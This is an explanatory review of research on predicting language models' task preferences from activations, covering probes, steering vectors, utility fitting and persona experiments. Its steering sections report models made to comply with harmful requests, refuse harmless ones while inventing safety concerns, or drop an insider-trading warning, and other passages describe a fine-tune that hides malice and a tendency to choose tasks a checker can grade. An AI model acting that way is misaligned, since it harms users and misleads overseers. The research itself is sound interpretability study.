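# Predicting a language model's preferences from its weights, circuits and activations

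## What it means to predict a preference from inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When offered a choice between two tasks, current chat models pick some kinds of work much more often than others, and researchers can rank tasks by how often they are picked. In at least that thin sense, a model has preferences. Researchers usually measure them by asking the model to choose many times. But everything a model does is computed from numbers that anyone with a copy can inspect, duplicate and alter, so it might be possible to predict its preferences from those numbers without asking.

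Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a model's weights and activations, treat prediction as one sign of success. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand how a network makes decisions when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal.

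Useful predictions are about choices nobody has given the model yet, the same model playing a different role, or the model after more training. Running the model on a choice trivially predicts that choice, but it predicts only that one and takes as much computation as making the choice.

### The numbers, and the tools for reading them

Suppose a user offers a chat model two tasks: (A) write a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends, or (B) put forty words in alphabetical order. The model has to name one.

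A language model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model turns input into output. They stay the same from one message to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so a message about stories and a message about word lists produce different activations.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes the update as

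h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = h₍ₗ₎ + F₍ₗ₎(h₍ₗ₎)

where h₍ₗ₎ is the stream at layer l, and F₍ₗ₎ is that layer's contribution: an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a step that works on each token separately. Just before the model replies, the stream at the last token has to carry whatever will make it write "A" or "B". That makes the last few tokens of the message a good place to look.

A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that tracks an identifiable property of the input or of the model's state. For example, the activations might move along a particular direction whenever the text contains a request for fiction. Features differ from components, such as attention heads and neurons, which are where computation happens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses. This is sensible because one neuron often responds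 to several unrelated things, and researchers have no list of the real variables to check against.

One tool for drawing up such a list is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector z whose entries are mostly zero. It computes z = ReLU(W_enc·h + b_enc), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and a decoder then reconstructs h as ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec. Ideally, one unit (an entry of z) is active for animal stories and another for repetitive lists. However, the reconstruction loses a lot of information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million units, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

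A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. For the two tasks, it might include an attention head that gathers what each option is about and a later head that turns the comparison between them into an answer letter. Researchers usually look for circuits by replacing one component's activations at a time and keeping the components whose replacement changes the answer.

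Two simpler tools matter most for preferences. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted on examples, that predicts some quantity, such as how strongly the model favours a task. Steering means adding a chosen vector v to the activations h during a run to see whether behaviour changes. The new activations are h′ = h + λv, where λ sets the strength. If adding v at the tokens of the word list makes the model switch from the story to sorting, v can influence the choice.

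*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) describes probing as measurement and steering as intervention. Each method helps address a limitation of the other, since a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the output, and strong enough steering can move a model along a direction it never uses in ordinary operation.

Although a transformer is highly nonlinear, Saurez and colleagues argue that its architecture forces weighted sums to work. The model scores possible next tokens with a linear operation on the final residual stream, so whatever separates "A" from "B" there must lie along a fixed direction. In a toy test, they instead trained a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage on modular division. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%, except in training runs where the model happened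 to find a more orderly solution. Their argument covers only what a model reads out linearly, and experiments must determine whether that includes anything like "how much I favour this task".

### Saying, choosing and scoring well

A model states a preference when a message asks which task it would prefer, it replies "A", and the conversation ends there. It reveals a preference when the message tells it to pick a task and do it, and it replies "A" and then does that task. The two cases share the same letter but differ in what follows it and in what the message indicated would follow.

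Most of the literature has studied stated preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer, but the chosen outcomes were never carried out. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) designed experiments in which models had to act on their choices. Each of twenty models named its chosen task on the first line of its response and then did the work. For long professional tasks, the researchers cut the output off after 300 tokens, but they didn't warn the models, which therefore had to choose as if they would do the whole task.

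Wang and colleagues call their design incentive-compatible, a term from experimental economics meaning that participants do best by choosing what they really want. Human subjects have money or effort at stake, but a model has only the task itself, and it is an open question whether sorting forty words is any burden to a model. The term may therefore be too strong. The design does at least test predictions against what the model does rather than what it says.

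Other researchers distinguish stated from revealed preferences differently. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines a stated preference as a principle that the model endorses in the abstract, and a revealed preference as its decision in a concrete scenario, such as a runaway trolley. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) also take revealed preferences from written dilemmas. Wang and colleagues object that the trolley scenario is still hypothetical. For the purpose of prediction they seem right, because the model's answer about an imagined case is just another statement.

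The measured gap between a model's stated principles and its choices in scenarios also depends heavily on the questionnaire. When Mahajan and colleagues let Llama-3.1-405B answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, the rank correlation between its priorities in those questions and in the scenarios rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When they allowed such answers in the scenarios too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of the 24 models they tested.

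Models' stated preferences predict some of their behaviour. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five frontier models which of 72 entities they preferred, and in separate conversations asked for advice on where a user should donate. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often when the advice concerned entities they liked less. But when told that a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for one of these entities, two models did slightly better for the ones they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference.

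Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested the same point further. They told seven models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Blind judges favoured the version written for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Versions written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in economic games. Preferences fitted only to a model's answers mispredicted what it did in the final round, most consistently over its own payoff, even though it had no later moves to plan for.

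A reward-relevant tendency is a disposition to do what training rewarded, or what the model represents as likely to score well. The example could include an extra line saying that an automatic checker will grade the response. A model shows this tendency if it then switches to the word list because a checker can mark a sorted list correct but can't easily grade a story. Its stated preference might still be for the story, and it might still pick the story whenever the prompt doesn't mention a checker.

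Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* discusses an AI that wants a grader to give it a high score, and another that wants training to reinforce its behaviour. The definition also covers a model that writes long answers simply because raters liked them, with no internal representation of reward. A probe trained to find "expected score" would miss that habit.

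A model's preferences are relative to a persona, the character it plays in a conversation, which by default is a helpful assistant. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between tasks while playing various characters, without changing its weights. When it played a mathematician with no patience for creative writing, writing a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends was among its three least-preferred tasks, out of those the researchers could measure well.

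### From choices to utilities

A large set of choices is hard to predict directly, so researchers first summarize it by giving each option a number, called a utility. They fit these numbers so that the differences between them reproduce the observed choices. A model's answer to the same question can vary, and many models tend to choose whichever option comes first, so researchers ask about each pair repeatedly and vary the order. This gives a frequency for each pair, such as one option being chosen 71 times out of 100.

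The most common way to turn frequencies into utilities in this literature is the model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which Mazeika and colleagues adopted. It assumes that the value of option i fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μi and variance σi², and that the values of different options fluctuate independently. On each occasion the higher value wins. The difference between two such values also follows a bell curve, so the probability of choosing i over j is

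P(i over j) = Φ((μi − μj)/√(σi² + σj²))

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t.

If the story has a mean of 1.2 and the word list a mean of 0.4, each with variance 1, the difference in means is 0.8 and the denominator is √2, about 1.41. Dividing gives about 0.57, and Φ(0.57) is about 0.71, so the model should pick the story roughly 71 times in 100. If both variances were 0.25 instead, it should pick the story about 87 times in 100. A small difference in means with low variance can therefore produce the same choice rate as a large difference with high variance.

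In practice, a computer works backwards from the recorded choices, searching for the means and variances that make them most probable. Adding 5 to every mean changes none of the predicted probabilities, and neither does doubling every mean and standard deviation, because the formula uses only differences between means relative to the noise. A utility of 1.2 therefore has no meaning on its own and can't be compared directly with a 1.2 from another model or persona.

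The formula also can't represent circular preferences. If a model usually picks the story over the word list, the word list over a crossword and the crossword over the story, no set of means will fit. A good fit is therefore evidence that the choices are coherent, and Mazeika and colleagues use it that way. In the largest models they tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes were circular. Wang and colleagues use the similar Bradley–Terry model, which replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve, and add a term for the effect of an option's position. They report scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 600 points means that the higher-scoring option is chosen about 97% of the time.

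### From activations to utilities

Once each task has a utility, fitting a probe is ordinary regression. The researcher runs the model on each task description, records the residual stream x at one layer and one token, and looks for a list of coefficients w and a constant b such that

μ̂ = w·x + b

comes close to the fitted utility μ. The dot means: multiply each activation by its coefficient and add up the results. The hat marks a prediction.

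Gilg and colleagues fitted their probes on 4,000 tasks, but the residual stream in Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 numbers, so each probe has more coefficients than training examples. Without any constraint, such a probe could match every training utility perfectly and still predict poorly on new tasks. Penalising large coefficients reduces this overfitting, and testing the probe only on tasks that were not used to fit it shows how well it generalises.

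Researchers usually score the predictions by their correlation, r, with the fitted utilities on those unseen tasks. The correlation is 1 when predictions and utilities lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in utilities that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for, so an r of 0.87 corresponds to about three quarters. Correlation does not depend on the scale or zero point of either quantity, which makes it suitable for utilities, whose scale and zero point are arbitrary.

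A high r can be misleading because r depends on the tasks in the pool as well as on the probe. Suppose half the tasks are harmful requests, with utilities averaging −2, and half are ordinary ones averaging +2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each half. A probe that detected only harmfulness would have an r of about 0.89, but it couldn't predict whether the model prefers the story or the word list.

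### Four demands of rising difficulty

"Predicting a preference" can therefore mean several things, so it is hard to compare studies' claims without knowing which kind of prediction each study attempted.

1. Read the preference while the model processes the option. The description of the story goes in, and the probe returns a number before the model has picked anything.
2. Predict it for new topics and personas. A probe fitted without a single piece of fiction has to place the story correctly, or a probe fitted on the default assistant has to notice that the mathematician would rather not write it.
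3. Forecast it before further training. Given today's model and a set of training data, say whether tomorrow's model will still choose the story.
4. Derive it from weights without running any input. Nobody shows the model the story or the word list, and the answer has to come from the stored numbers alone.

The investigator has less to work with at each step. To read a preference, they need activations from the option in question and known utilities for similar options. On a new topic, they don't have those utilities. In a forecast, they have no activations from the future model, because the weight update (the difference between the weights after further training and before it) doesn't exist yet. With weights alone, they have no activations at all and must deduce what dozens of nonlinear layers would do with a request without running the model on it.

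The order is rough. A developer who trains a model on thousands of refusals to sort words hardly needs a theory to predict that it will refuse. Unintended side effects of training are harder to predict.

Most published successes meet only the first two demands. For example, Gilg and colleagues' probes predict utilities well on unseen tasks and on topics excluded when the probes were fitted, but less well across personas. Sharkey and colleagues list predicting what a model will learn during training as one of the field's open problems. They also say that interpretability research has mostly studied activations and has rarely examined how weights produce them.

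The harder demands are also harder to test. When someone claims to have found a disposition in a model's weights, there may be no agreed answer to check the claim against. One solution is a planted tendency, a behaviour that researchers train into a model so that they know the correct answer when they check an investigator's.

### The question every method has to face

White-box methods use a model's weights or activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. White-box methods take more effort and require access that outsiders often lack, so each one should be tested on whether it predicts preferences better than asking the model or reading the text of the option.

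Asking a model about its preferences is a strong alternative to predicting them from its internals. Slama and colleagues had each of their five models rank 36 entities in a single reply, and these rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with those from thousands of pairwise questions. Zhou and Ackerman found that utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices between the same outcomes 94.4% of the time on average, with no access to activations. A model's answers can change with the wording of the question, but this also affects the probe, because its training targets are built from the model's answers.

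A probe can't predict the choices that supplied its training targets much better than asking the model does, so any large advantage has to come from elsewhere, such as handling new options. A fitted utility exists only for options already put to the model, whereas a probe gives a number for any new option after a single run. A pool of 6,000 tasks contains about 18 million pairs, and although researchers sample only a small fraction of them, the number of comparisons still grows with every task they add. But asking the model to rate a new task from one to ten also takes a single run, so the fair comparison is with whichever working question takes the least compute.

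Researchers more easily forget that a preference can also be predicted from the text of the options. Most people could guess, without opening the model, that a chat model will favour a request for a children's story over a request for help with fraud. To measure how far such guessing goes, Gilg and colleagues used a separate network to turn the text into vectors and fitted a second probe on those vectors to predict the same utilities. That network wasn't making the choice, so its vectors mainly describe what the task is about. The original probes did better, and by a wider margin on topics left out of the fitting. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because a probe trained on utilities may pick up some information about value from any good description of a text.

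Such comparisons are less common than they should be. Sharkey and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers rarely test their tools against fair baselines on tasks they haven't hand-picked, and that when they do, the tools have not proved consistently useful. The case for looking inside a model would be strongest if its answers were misleading, because asking it would then fail. But a probe trained on misleading answers learns to predict those answers. Investigators therefore need to train the probe in a situation where they can trust the model's choices, and they need some reason to think that what it learned there still holds when the model's answers are misleading.

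## Readouts trained on a model's own choices

Mazeika and colleagues looked for utilities inside language models as well as in their answers. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking Earth. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and most experiments asked each question ten times. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" regardless of which outcome had that label, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick one option. Counting such pairs as 50–50 made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting choices left out of the fit.

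They then ran each model on the outcomes one at a time, recorded its activations, and used linear probes to compute a mean and a variance for each outcome from those activations. They put the means and variances into the Thurstone formula and fitted the probes' coefficients to reproduce the model's choices. On held-out comparisons, the probes were more accurate in deeper layers and larger models. In the largest models, they were almost as accurate as utilities fitted in the usual way, with a separate mean and variance for every outcome.

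Mazeika and colleagues take this as evidence that large models represent utilities internally, but the trend has more mundane explanations. Larger models also choose more consistently, which makes their choices easier for any good method to predict. Ordinary fitted utilities cover only outcomes that have already been compared, so the test probably used new pairs of outcomes that were already in the training data. With only 500 outcomes, overfitting is a serious risk, and it grows with the width of the model. A stricter test would use options that were not in the probe's training data, and would check whether the text of the options predicts the choices as well as the probe does.

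### Predicting choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues ran such a test using revealed preferences. They drew 6,000 tasks from five public collections: real conversations with ChatGPT, general instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that put a model's values in conflict. In an earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, each task appeared in about fifteen comparisons. Utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the original ones, so measurement noise can explain only a little of a probe's error.

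The researchers studied Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They fitted each probe on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to set the penalty on large coefficients, and tested the probe on the last 1,000. The utilities of the test tasks came from a separate run of comparisons, so a probe could not raise its score by fitting the quirks of a single run.

Gilg and colleagues gave the model one task at a time, as an ordinary request, and recorded the residual stream at the boundary between the user's message and the reply, so none of the activations came from the choices themselves. The probe therefore scores each task on its own, and the predicted choice between two tasks is the one with the higher score.

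Using a single task answers an objection from a reader in the discussion of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*. The reader suspected that the probe might only detect which option was likely to appear later in the text, as it might if the model were asked to choose between two statements about Abraham Lincoln. With a single task, there is no choice between options to detect. However, a model that has just read a request may already be set to comply or refuse, and a probe could predict many of the model's preferences from that distinction alone.

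On the 1,000 test tasks, the probes' predictions correlated with the utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The researchers also sorted the tasks into 14 topics and, for each topic, fitted a probe on the other 13 to predict the utilities of its tasks. The correlations fell slightly, to about 0.83 and 0.87. These correlations pool the predictions for all the topics, so they reflect how well the probes predict differences between topics as well as how well they rank the tasks within each one. The left-out topics also resembled some of the others. For example, a probe fitted without the tasks labelled "harmful request" may still have been fitted on tasks labelled "security and legal", which Gemma also tends to avoid.

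A probe with a correlation of 0.87 can still mispredict many of the model's choices. In the earlier report, a Gemma probe with a correlation of 0.86 picked the task that the model would choose in 77% of pairs. Guessing would be right in 50% of pairs, and the fitted utilities are right in only about 87%, because a single number per task can't reproduce every choice.

### How much of this is in the text?

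The earlier report measured how much of the probe's success a description of the task can match. On unseen topics, the chat model's activations gave a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the base model (Gemma before it was trained to be an assistant) and 0.35 for a small text encoder (a separate network that turns text into vectors).

The last figure made the probe look better than it should. A reader pointed out that the encoder had only 22 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Gemma. The author agreed and tried Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an encoder with 8 billion parameters, which did almost as well as the base model. On unseen topics, a good text embedding predicts somewhat under 40% of the variation in utilities, and the chat model's activations predict about two thirds. Gilg and colleagues kept the larger encoder as their baseline.

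Another result also suggests that much of the signal comes from surface features of the text. A probe on Gemma's second layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached a correlation of about 0.6 on new tasks from familiar topics. Accuracy then rose smoothly through the later layers and levelled off around layers 26 to 35.

Chat training could explain the remaining gap between the chat model and the text even if the model doesn't value anything. It might simply teach the model to gather information about a request at the end of the user's message, which would give a probe at that position a better summary of the task. In the discussion, the author accepted that a comparison with the base model can't rule this out. A reader suggested comparing two models' activations and preferences. If model A's activations predict A's preferences better than B's, and B's activations predict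 B's preferences better than A's, the probes must be picking up something specific to each model. This would be a good test, although it needs two models whose preferences differ more than those of current chat models usually do.

None of these comparisons shows whether the probe beats asking the model to rate the task from one to ten.

### Keeping the task and changing the preference

Gilg and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and evaluative representations. An ice cream can be represented as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. If Gemma likes mathematics, a descriptive probe might predict this preference by detecting mathematics and giving mathematical tasks a high score. If something then made Gemma dislike mathematics, the probe would still give those tasks a high score, because Gemma's activations would still indicate that they were mathematical.

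So the researchers changed the model's preferences and kept the tasks the same. They added an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese", then measured how much more or less often the model chose each task and how far the probe's score for that task moved. The earlier report describes eight subjects that were not training topics, including cats, gardening and rainy weather, with a positive and a negative instruction for each. On tasks about the subject named in the instruction, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

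That figure makes the probe look more accurate than it is, because the instructions sharply raise the model's preference for some tasks and sharply lower it for others, and a probe that got only the direction right would already have a high correlation. Across all tasks, including those unrelated to the instruction, the correlation was 0.65. The earlier report also describes a stricter test, in which the researchers remeasured the model's utilities under each instruction. The new utilities barely correlated with the old ones (0.11), but the original probe, applied to the new activations, predicted them with a correlation of 0.63. This is well below the probe's usual accuracy, but it would be very hard to explain if the probe had learned only which kinds of task the default assistant likes.

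It's also possible that the probe just detects praise or dislike of a subject in the instruction. Two further tests make this less likely. In one, an instruction made the model love cheese and find mathematics tedious, or the other way round, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The instruction didn't specify how to weigh the two. Changes in the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in choice over 48 such conditions.

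In the other test, the model read a ten-sentence biography of the character it was to play. The biography had two versions that differed in only one sentence. In one example, the character was either fascinated by TED talks on AI or found them painfully dull. When the researchers compared the two versions, Gemma's probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases, and Qwen's did so in 26 of 28. Both of Qwen's misses involved the same mathematics problem.

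### A character who prefers harm

An evil persona is a harder test because it should reverse one of the strongest preferences that chat training instils. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They then supplied a response that fulfilled each request and recorded the activations at the end of the response.

For the default assistant on Gemma, the harmful request in each pair scored 4.52 points lower than the benign one on average. Under the evil persona, a character called Damien Kross who takes pleasure in suffering, the harmful request scored 1.15 points higher. A probe fitted to the text encoder's vectors for the same conversations still scored the benign requests higher under the evil persona, by 1.01 points, compared with 3.23 for the assistant. Aura, a persona that believes it has experiences of its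 own, reduced the gap on Gemma without reversing it, so not every elaborate persona causes a reversal.

This is the best evidence that the probe picks up more than the content of a conversation, but it is narrow. The gap changed sign cleanly only on Gemma, and only after the supplied response. On Qwen it didn't cross zero even then. At the end of the user's message, it shrank towards zero on both models but didn't cross it. Predicting the evil character's choices requires the reading at the end of the user's message, before the model has answered, and the average score there still doesn't favour harm. The text encoder also separated harmful from benign requests better than the probe did at that point.

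The probe generalised to some inputs that aren't tasks. It gave true statements higher scores than false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations on Gemma and 1.3 on Qwen. When Gemma played a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by about the same margin. But the encoder's scores for true and false statements also reversed when the instruction was to lie, so this reversal is weaker evidence about Gemma's internals than the one for harm. Results on political statements were mixed. A partisan instruction reversed the scores on Qwen, whereas on Gemma there was a large gap when the model played a Democrat and almost none when it played a Republican.

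### One probe, several personas

In these tests the preferences came from instructions, and the researchers checked the probe mostly on tasks chosen to match those preferences. They also asked whether a probe fitted on the default assistant could predict all of a different character's choices. They ran the full measurement on six personas with clearly different tastes: Damien Kross, Aura, the mathematician who dislikes creative writing, a strategist who craves influence, a contrarian, and a slacker who prefers whatever takes the least effort.

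A probe could score well on a persona just because the persona's tastes are similar to the assistant's. To check for this, Gilg and colleagues also used the assistant's own utilities to predict each persona's. The probe did better for every persona. For the evil persona, the probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the persona's utilities, compared with −0.146 for the assistant's utilities.

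The difference shows that the probe doesn't merely reproduce the assistant's preferences, but it still predicts the evil persona's preferences poorly. A correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in them. The result is also fragile. In the earlier report, a probe from a neighbouring layer and token gave a correlation of −0.16 for the same persona, Damien Kross, which is no better than assuming that he wants what the assistant wants.

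Gilg and colleagues repeated this with a probe fitted on each of the seven personas, including the assistant. Every probe predicted every other persona's choices better than the corresponding baseline, with an average correlation of about 0.44 across the 42 pairings. The contrarian's probe transferred best, although it was the worst at predicting its own persona's choices. The slacker's probe was the best on its own persona but transferred worst. Perhaps the slacker's choices depend mostly on a task's length and difficulty, which are easy for a probe to learn but affect the other personas' choices less.

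The probes also remain strongly biased towards the persona that supplied their training data. With the assistant excluded, a probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the persona it was trained on, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Gilg and colleagues found no general pull towards the assistant's preferences. If a single underlying agent plays every character, as some people think, one might expect the predictions to lean towards some common set of preferences. But after accounting for the two personas involved, the researchers found that what remained of the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the assistant's.

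Training a probe on more personas helps it generalize to new ones. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on an unfamiliar persona rose from 0.49 for a probe fitted on one persona to 0.71 for a probe fitted on four. Anyone building such a readout for practical use should probably add more personas before adding more tasks.

### Steering choices on Gemma

To find out whether Gemma's choices respond to what the probe reads, Gilg and colleagues steered along the probe's direction while the model chose between two tasks. If v is that direction scaled to length 1 and n is the average length of an activation vector at the chosen layer, they changed the activations as follows:

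h′ = h + c·n·v on the tokens of one task

h′ = h − c·n·v on the tokens of the other

At layer 23, increasing c from −0.06 to +0.06 raised the rate at which Gemma chose the first of these tasks from about 1% to about 99%, excluding refusals. The vector added at each token was at most 6% as long as a typical activation vector. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect. Steering also worked when one task was harmful and the other benign, so it can override one of the model's firmest preferences.

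The earlier report found a shift of only about 17% on borderline pairs, using the direction from layer 31. The choice of layer probably explains much of the improvement, because steering on Gemma works between layers 17 and 26, while the probe predicts best around layer 32. Gilg and colleagues call the range exploratory because they added the strongest setting after seeing results for the test pairs, and some of those pairs shared tasks with the ones they had used to choose the layer. An effect this large is unlikely to depend on either choice.

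Steering only one of the tasks had a weaker effect. When both tasks were benign, subtracting the vector from one made Gemma avoid it completely, but adding the vector made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most ordinary tasks about as highly as it can.

The same direction, taken from the assistant's probe, also controlled the choices of the six personas, moving the average rate from about 5% to about 95%. Damien Kross chose the benign task when the researchers added the direction at the benign task. This counts against the interpretation that the direction just makes the model obey its instructions more closely, since it should then push him towards the harmful task wherever it is added.

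Outside forced choices, adding the vector throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. At high positive settings, Gemma once rated its willingness to do a task at 12 out of 10, but it also refused some work as beneath it, which suggests that the vector doesn't represent only compliance. Adding the vector made replies under the evil persona more evil, while the assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale.

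Gilg and colleagues could also alter how Gemma judged one passage in a long document. In one scenario, a finance chief wants help with an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the vector to the incriminating passage suppressed the warning the model would otherwise give. In innocent versions of such documents, subtracting the vector from the matching passage made the model report nonexistent ethical problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when the researchers steered an unrelated passage of similar length.

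### Where the causal account runs out

Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, with a correlation of about 0.95 at the layer in question, but steering changed Qwen's choice rate by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Gilg and colleagues tried six layers, and at the best one they also tried settings far stronger than those that work on Gemma. The largest shift they saw was 0.17. This pilot used only ten pairs of tasks, so it can't establish much about small effects, but an effect as large as Gemma's would have been hard to miss.

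Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, and other researchers have found that adding a single vector has less effect on such models. Qwen may therefore use the same kind of representation but be harder to steer. Alternatively, the probe may read a by-product of whatever determines Qwen's choices. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence that a preference vector controls choice comes from only one model.

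Even on Gemma, the vector isn't the only one that works. The researchers fitted a probe, removed its direction from the activations, fitted another on what remained, and repeated this several times, so each new probe was orthogonal to the earlier ones. Predictions hardly got worse on familiar topics but collapsed on unseen topics after the first removal, which suggests that the later probes rely on facts about particular topics, such as that this model likes algebra.

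The results for personas weaken the case that the original direction is special. On a set of instructions and characters that altered the model's preferences, the second probe did almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. Gilg and colleagues conclude that personas change preferences along at least two dimensions, and they claim only that there is a direction that predicts and steers preferences.

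They also deleted the original direction from every token's residual stream while Gemma was choosing. If Gemma depended on that direction, its choices should have changed, but they stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even at layer 23, where steering is most powerful. Oddly, deleting a random direction had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and 96% of choices the same. The researchers suggest that the model spreads its choice over many directions, some of which a random deletion may disturb. This could explain why deleting the probe's direction changes so little, but not why deleting a random one changes more. Until that difference is explained, the safest conclusion is that a strong push along the probe's direction can determine Gemma's choice, although Gemma doesn't depend on that direction in ordinary operation.

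Another experiment suggests where the model stores its choice. Gilg and colleagues presented the same two tasks in the opposite order, recorded the activations at the end-of-turn token (the marker that closes the user's message), and pasted them into the original run. Gemma switched its choice on 57% of about 9,600 prompts. Pasting at a single layer switched the choice more than half the time from layer 28 to layer 34, but hardly ever from layer 35 on. This is consistent with the model evaluating the tasks as it processes them, storing a decision at the end of the message, and using it a few layers later.

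It seems to store partly a position and partly a task. In a smaller set where pasting switched the choice 84% of the time, renaming the tasks from A and B to 1 and 2 reduced this only to 75%, while replacing both tasks with unrelated ones reduced it to 31%. In that 31% of cases, the model apparently followed an instruction to choose whichever task was in a given position. A probe at that token during a real choice would therefore read a decision the model had already made, which is one reason to prefer activations from single tasks for prediction.

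### When training changes the character

Prompt instructions created all the personas so far, and the weights stayed the same. Developers will more often want to know about preferences that come from further training.

Results on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, are moderately good. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe on the standard chat version and applied it to eleven versions that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, such as sarcastic, remorseful or poetic. For all eleven, the probe predicted preferences better than a baseline that assumed they hadn't changed. One version had learned to hide malice in apparently helpful advice. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's and 0.25 with the probe's predictions, similar to the result for Damien Kross on Gemma. These figures use the best of five layers for each character, so they are somewhat optimistic.

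The transfer failed on Qwen. The researchers trained it on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, and it then chose the harmful task 78% of the time while staying about as capable as before. Its preferences were still readable, since a new probe fitted to the sadist's own choices reached a correlation of 0.71. But the assistant's probe predicted the sadist's preferences with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the assistant's with a correlation of +0.05. Because the sadist ranks topics in roughly the opposite order to the assistant, −0.10 might still be better than assuming the sadist kept the assistant's preferences, but it is too weak to be a useful prediction.

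The difference could have several causes. The researchers used only one training recipe, and Qwen has fifteen times as many parameters as the Llama model. They suggest that small models may have to represent different characters' preferences along shared directions, while larger ones have room to keep them separate. One failure on one model isn't enough to establish this, but if it is right, transfer between personas will get worse as models grow, and the encouraging results on Gemma and Llama will be a poor guide to the largest systems.

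The successful readouts therefore require several thousand tasks, about fifteen comparisons for each, and a model whose preferences haven't changed too much since those comparisons were made. Then a probe can predict which of two new tasks a model is likely to choose from a single pass over each, even on a topic left out of the probe's training. But Slama and colleagues found no sign that models' preferences affected how well they performed on complex agentic tasks, so even a perfect readout of those preferences would not have helped an investigator predict the quality of the work.

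Further training removes the last of these conditions, and the probe's scores don't show that this has happened. The scores for the sadistic Qwen looked normal, and only a comparison with new choices from the model showed that they were wrong. After each substantial update, a developer would therefore have to question the new model again to check whether the old probe still worked, and the answers would already reveal many of the preferences the probe was supposed to predict.

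## Errors that make preferences look easier to read than they are

A probe's accuracy depends on both what the model represents and how the researcher builds the test. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects two earlier versions of the same study. In the first version, a small evaluator network picked the reply a person had preferred in 95.2% of pairs, and a linear probe did so in 84.5%. After the corrections, both are right in a little over 60% of pairs.

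### Three mistakes in one study

The model was Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. Kirin ran Ouro on both versions of each conversation, recorded its activations, and trained small readouts on them to predict which reply the person chose.

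The target was therefore human preference, and nobody asked Ouro to choose anything. A model can represent what people tend to like without favouring it, so these percentages are weak evidence about whether Ouro's own preferences can be read. But the mistakes are easy to make in any study that compares options in pairs.

The evaluator was biased towards whichever reply came first. Kirin had shuffled the replies during training, but in the test the person's preferred reply always came first. When Kirin reran the test, the evaluator scored 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the preferred reply second. In about three quarters of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

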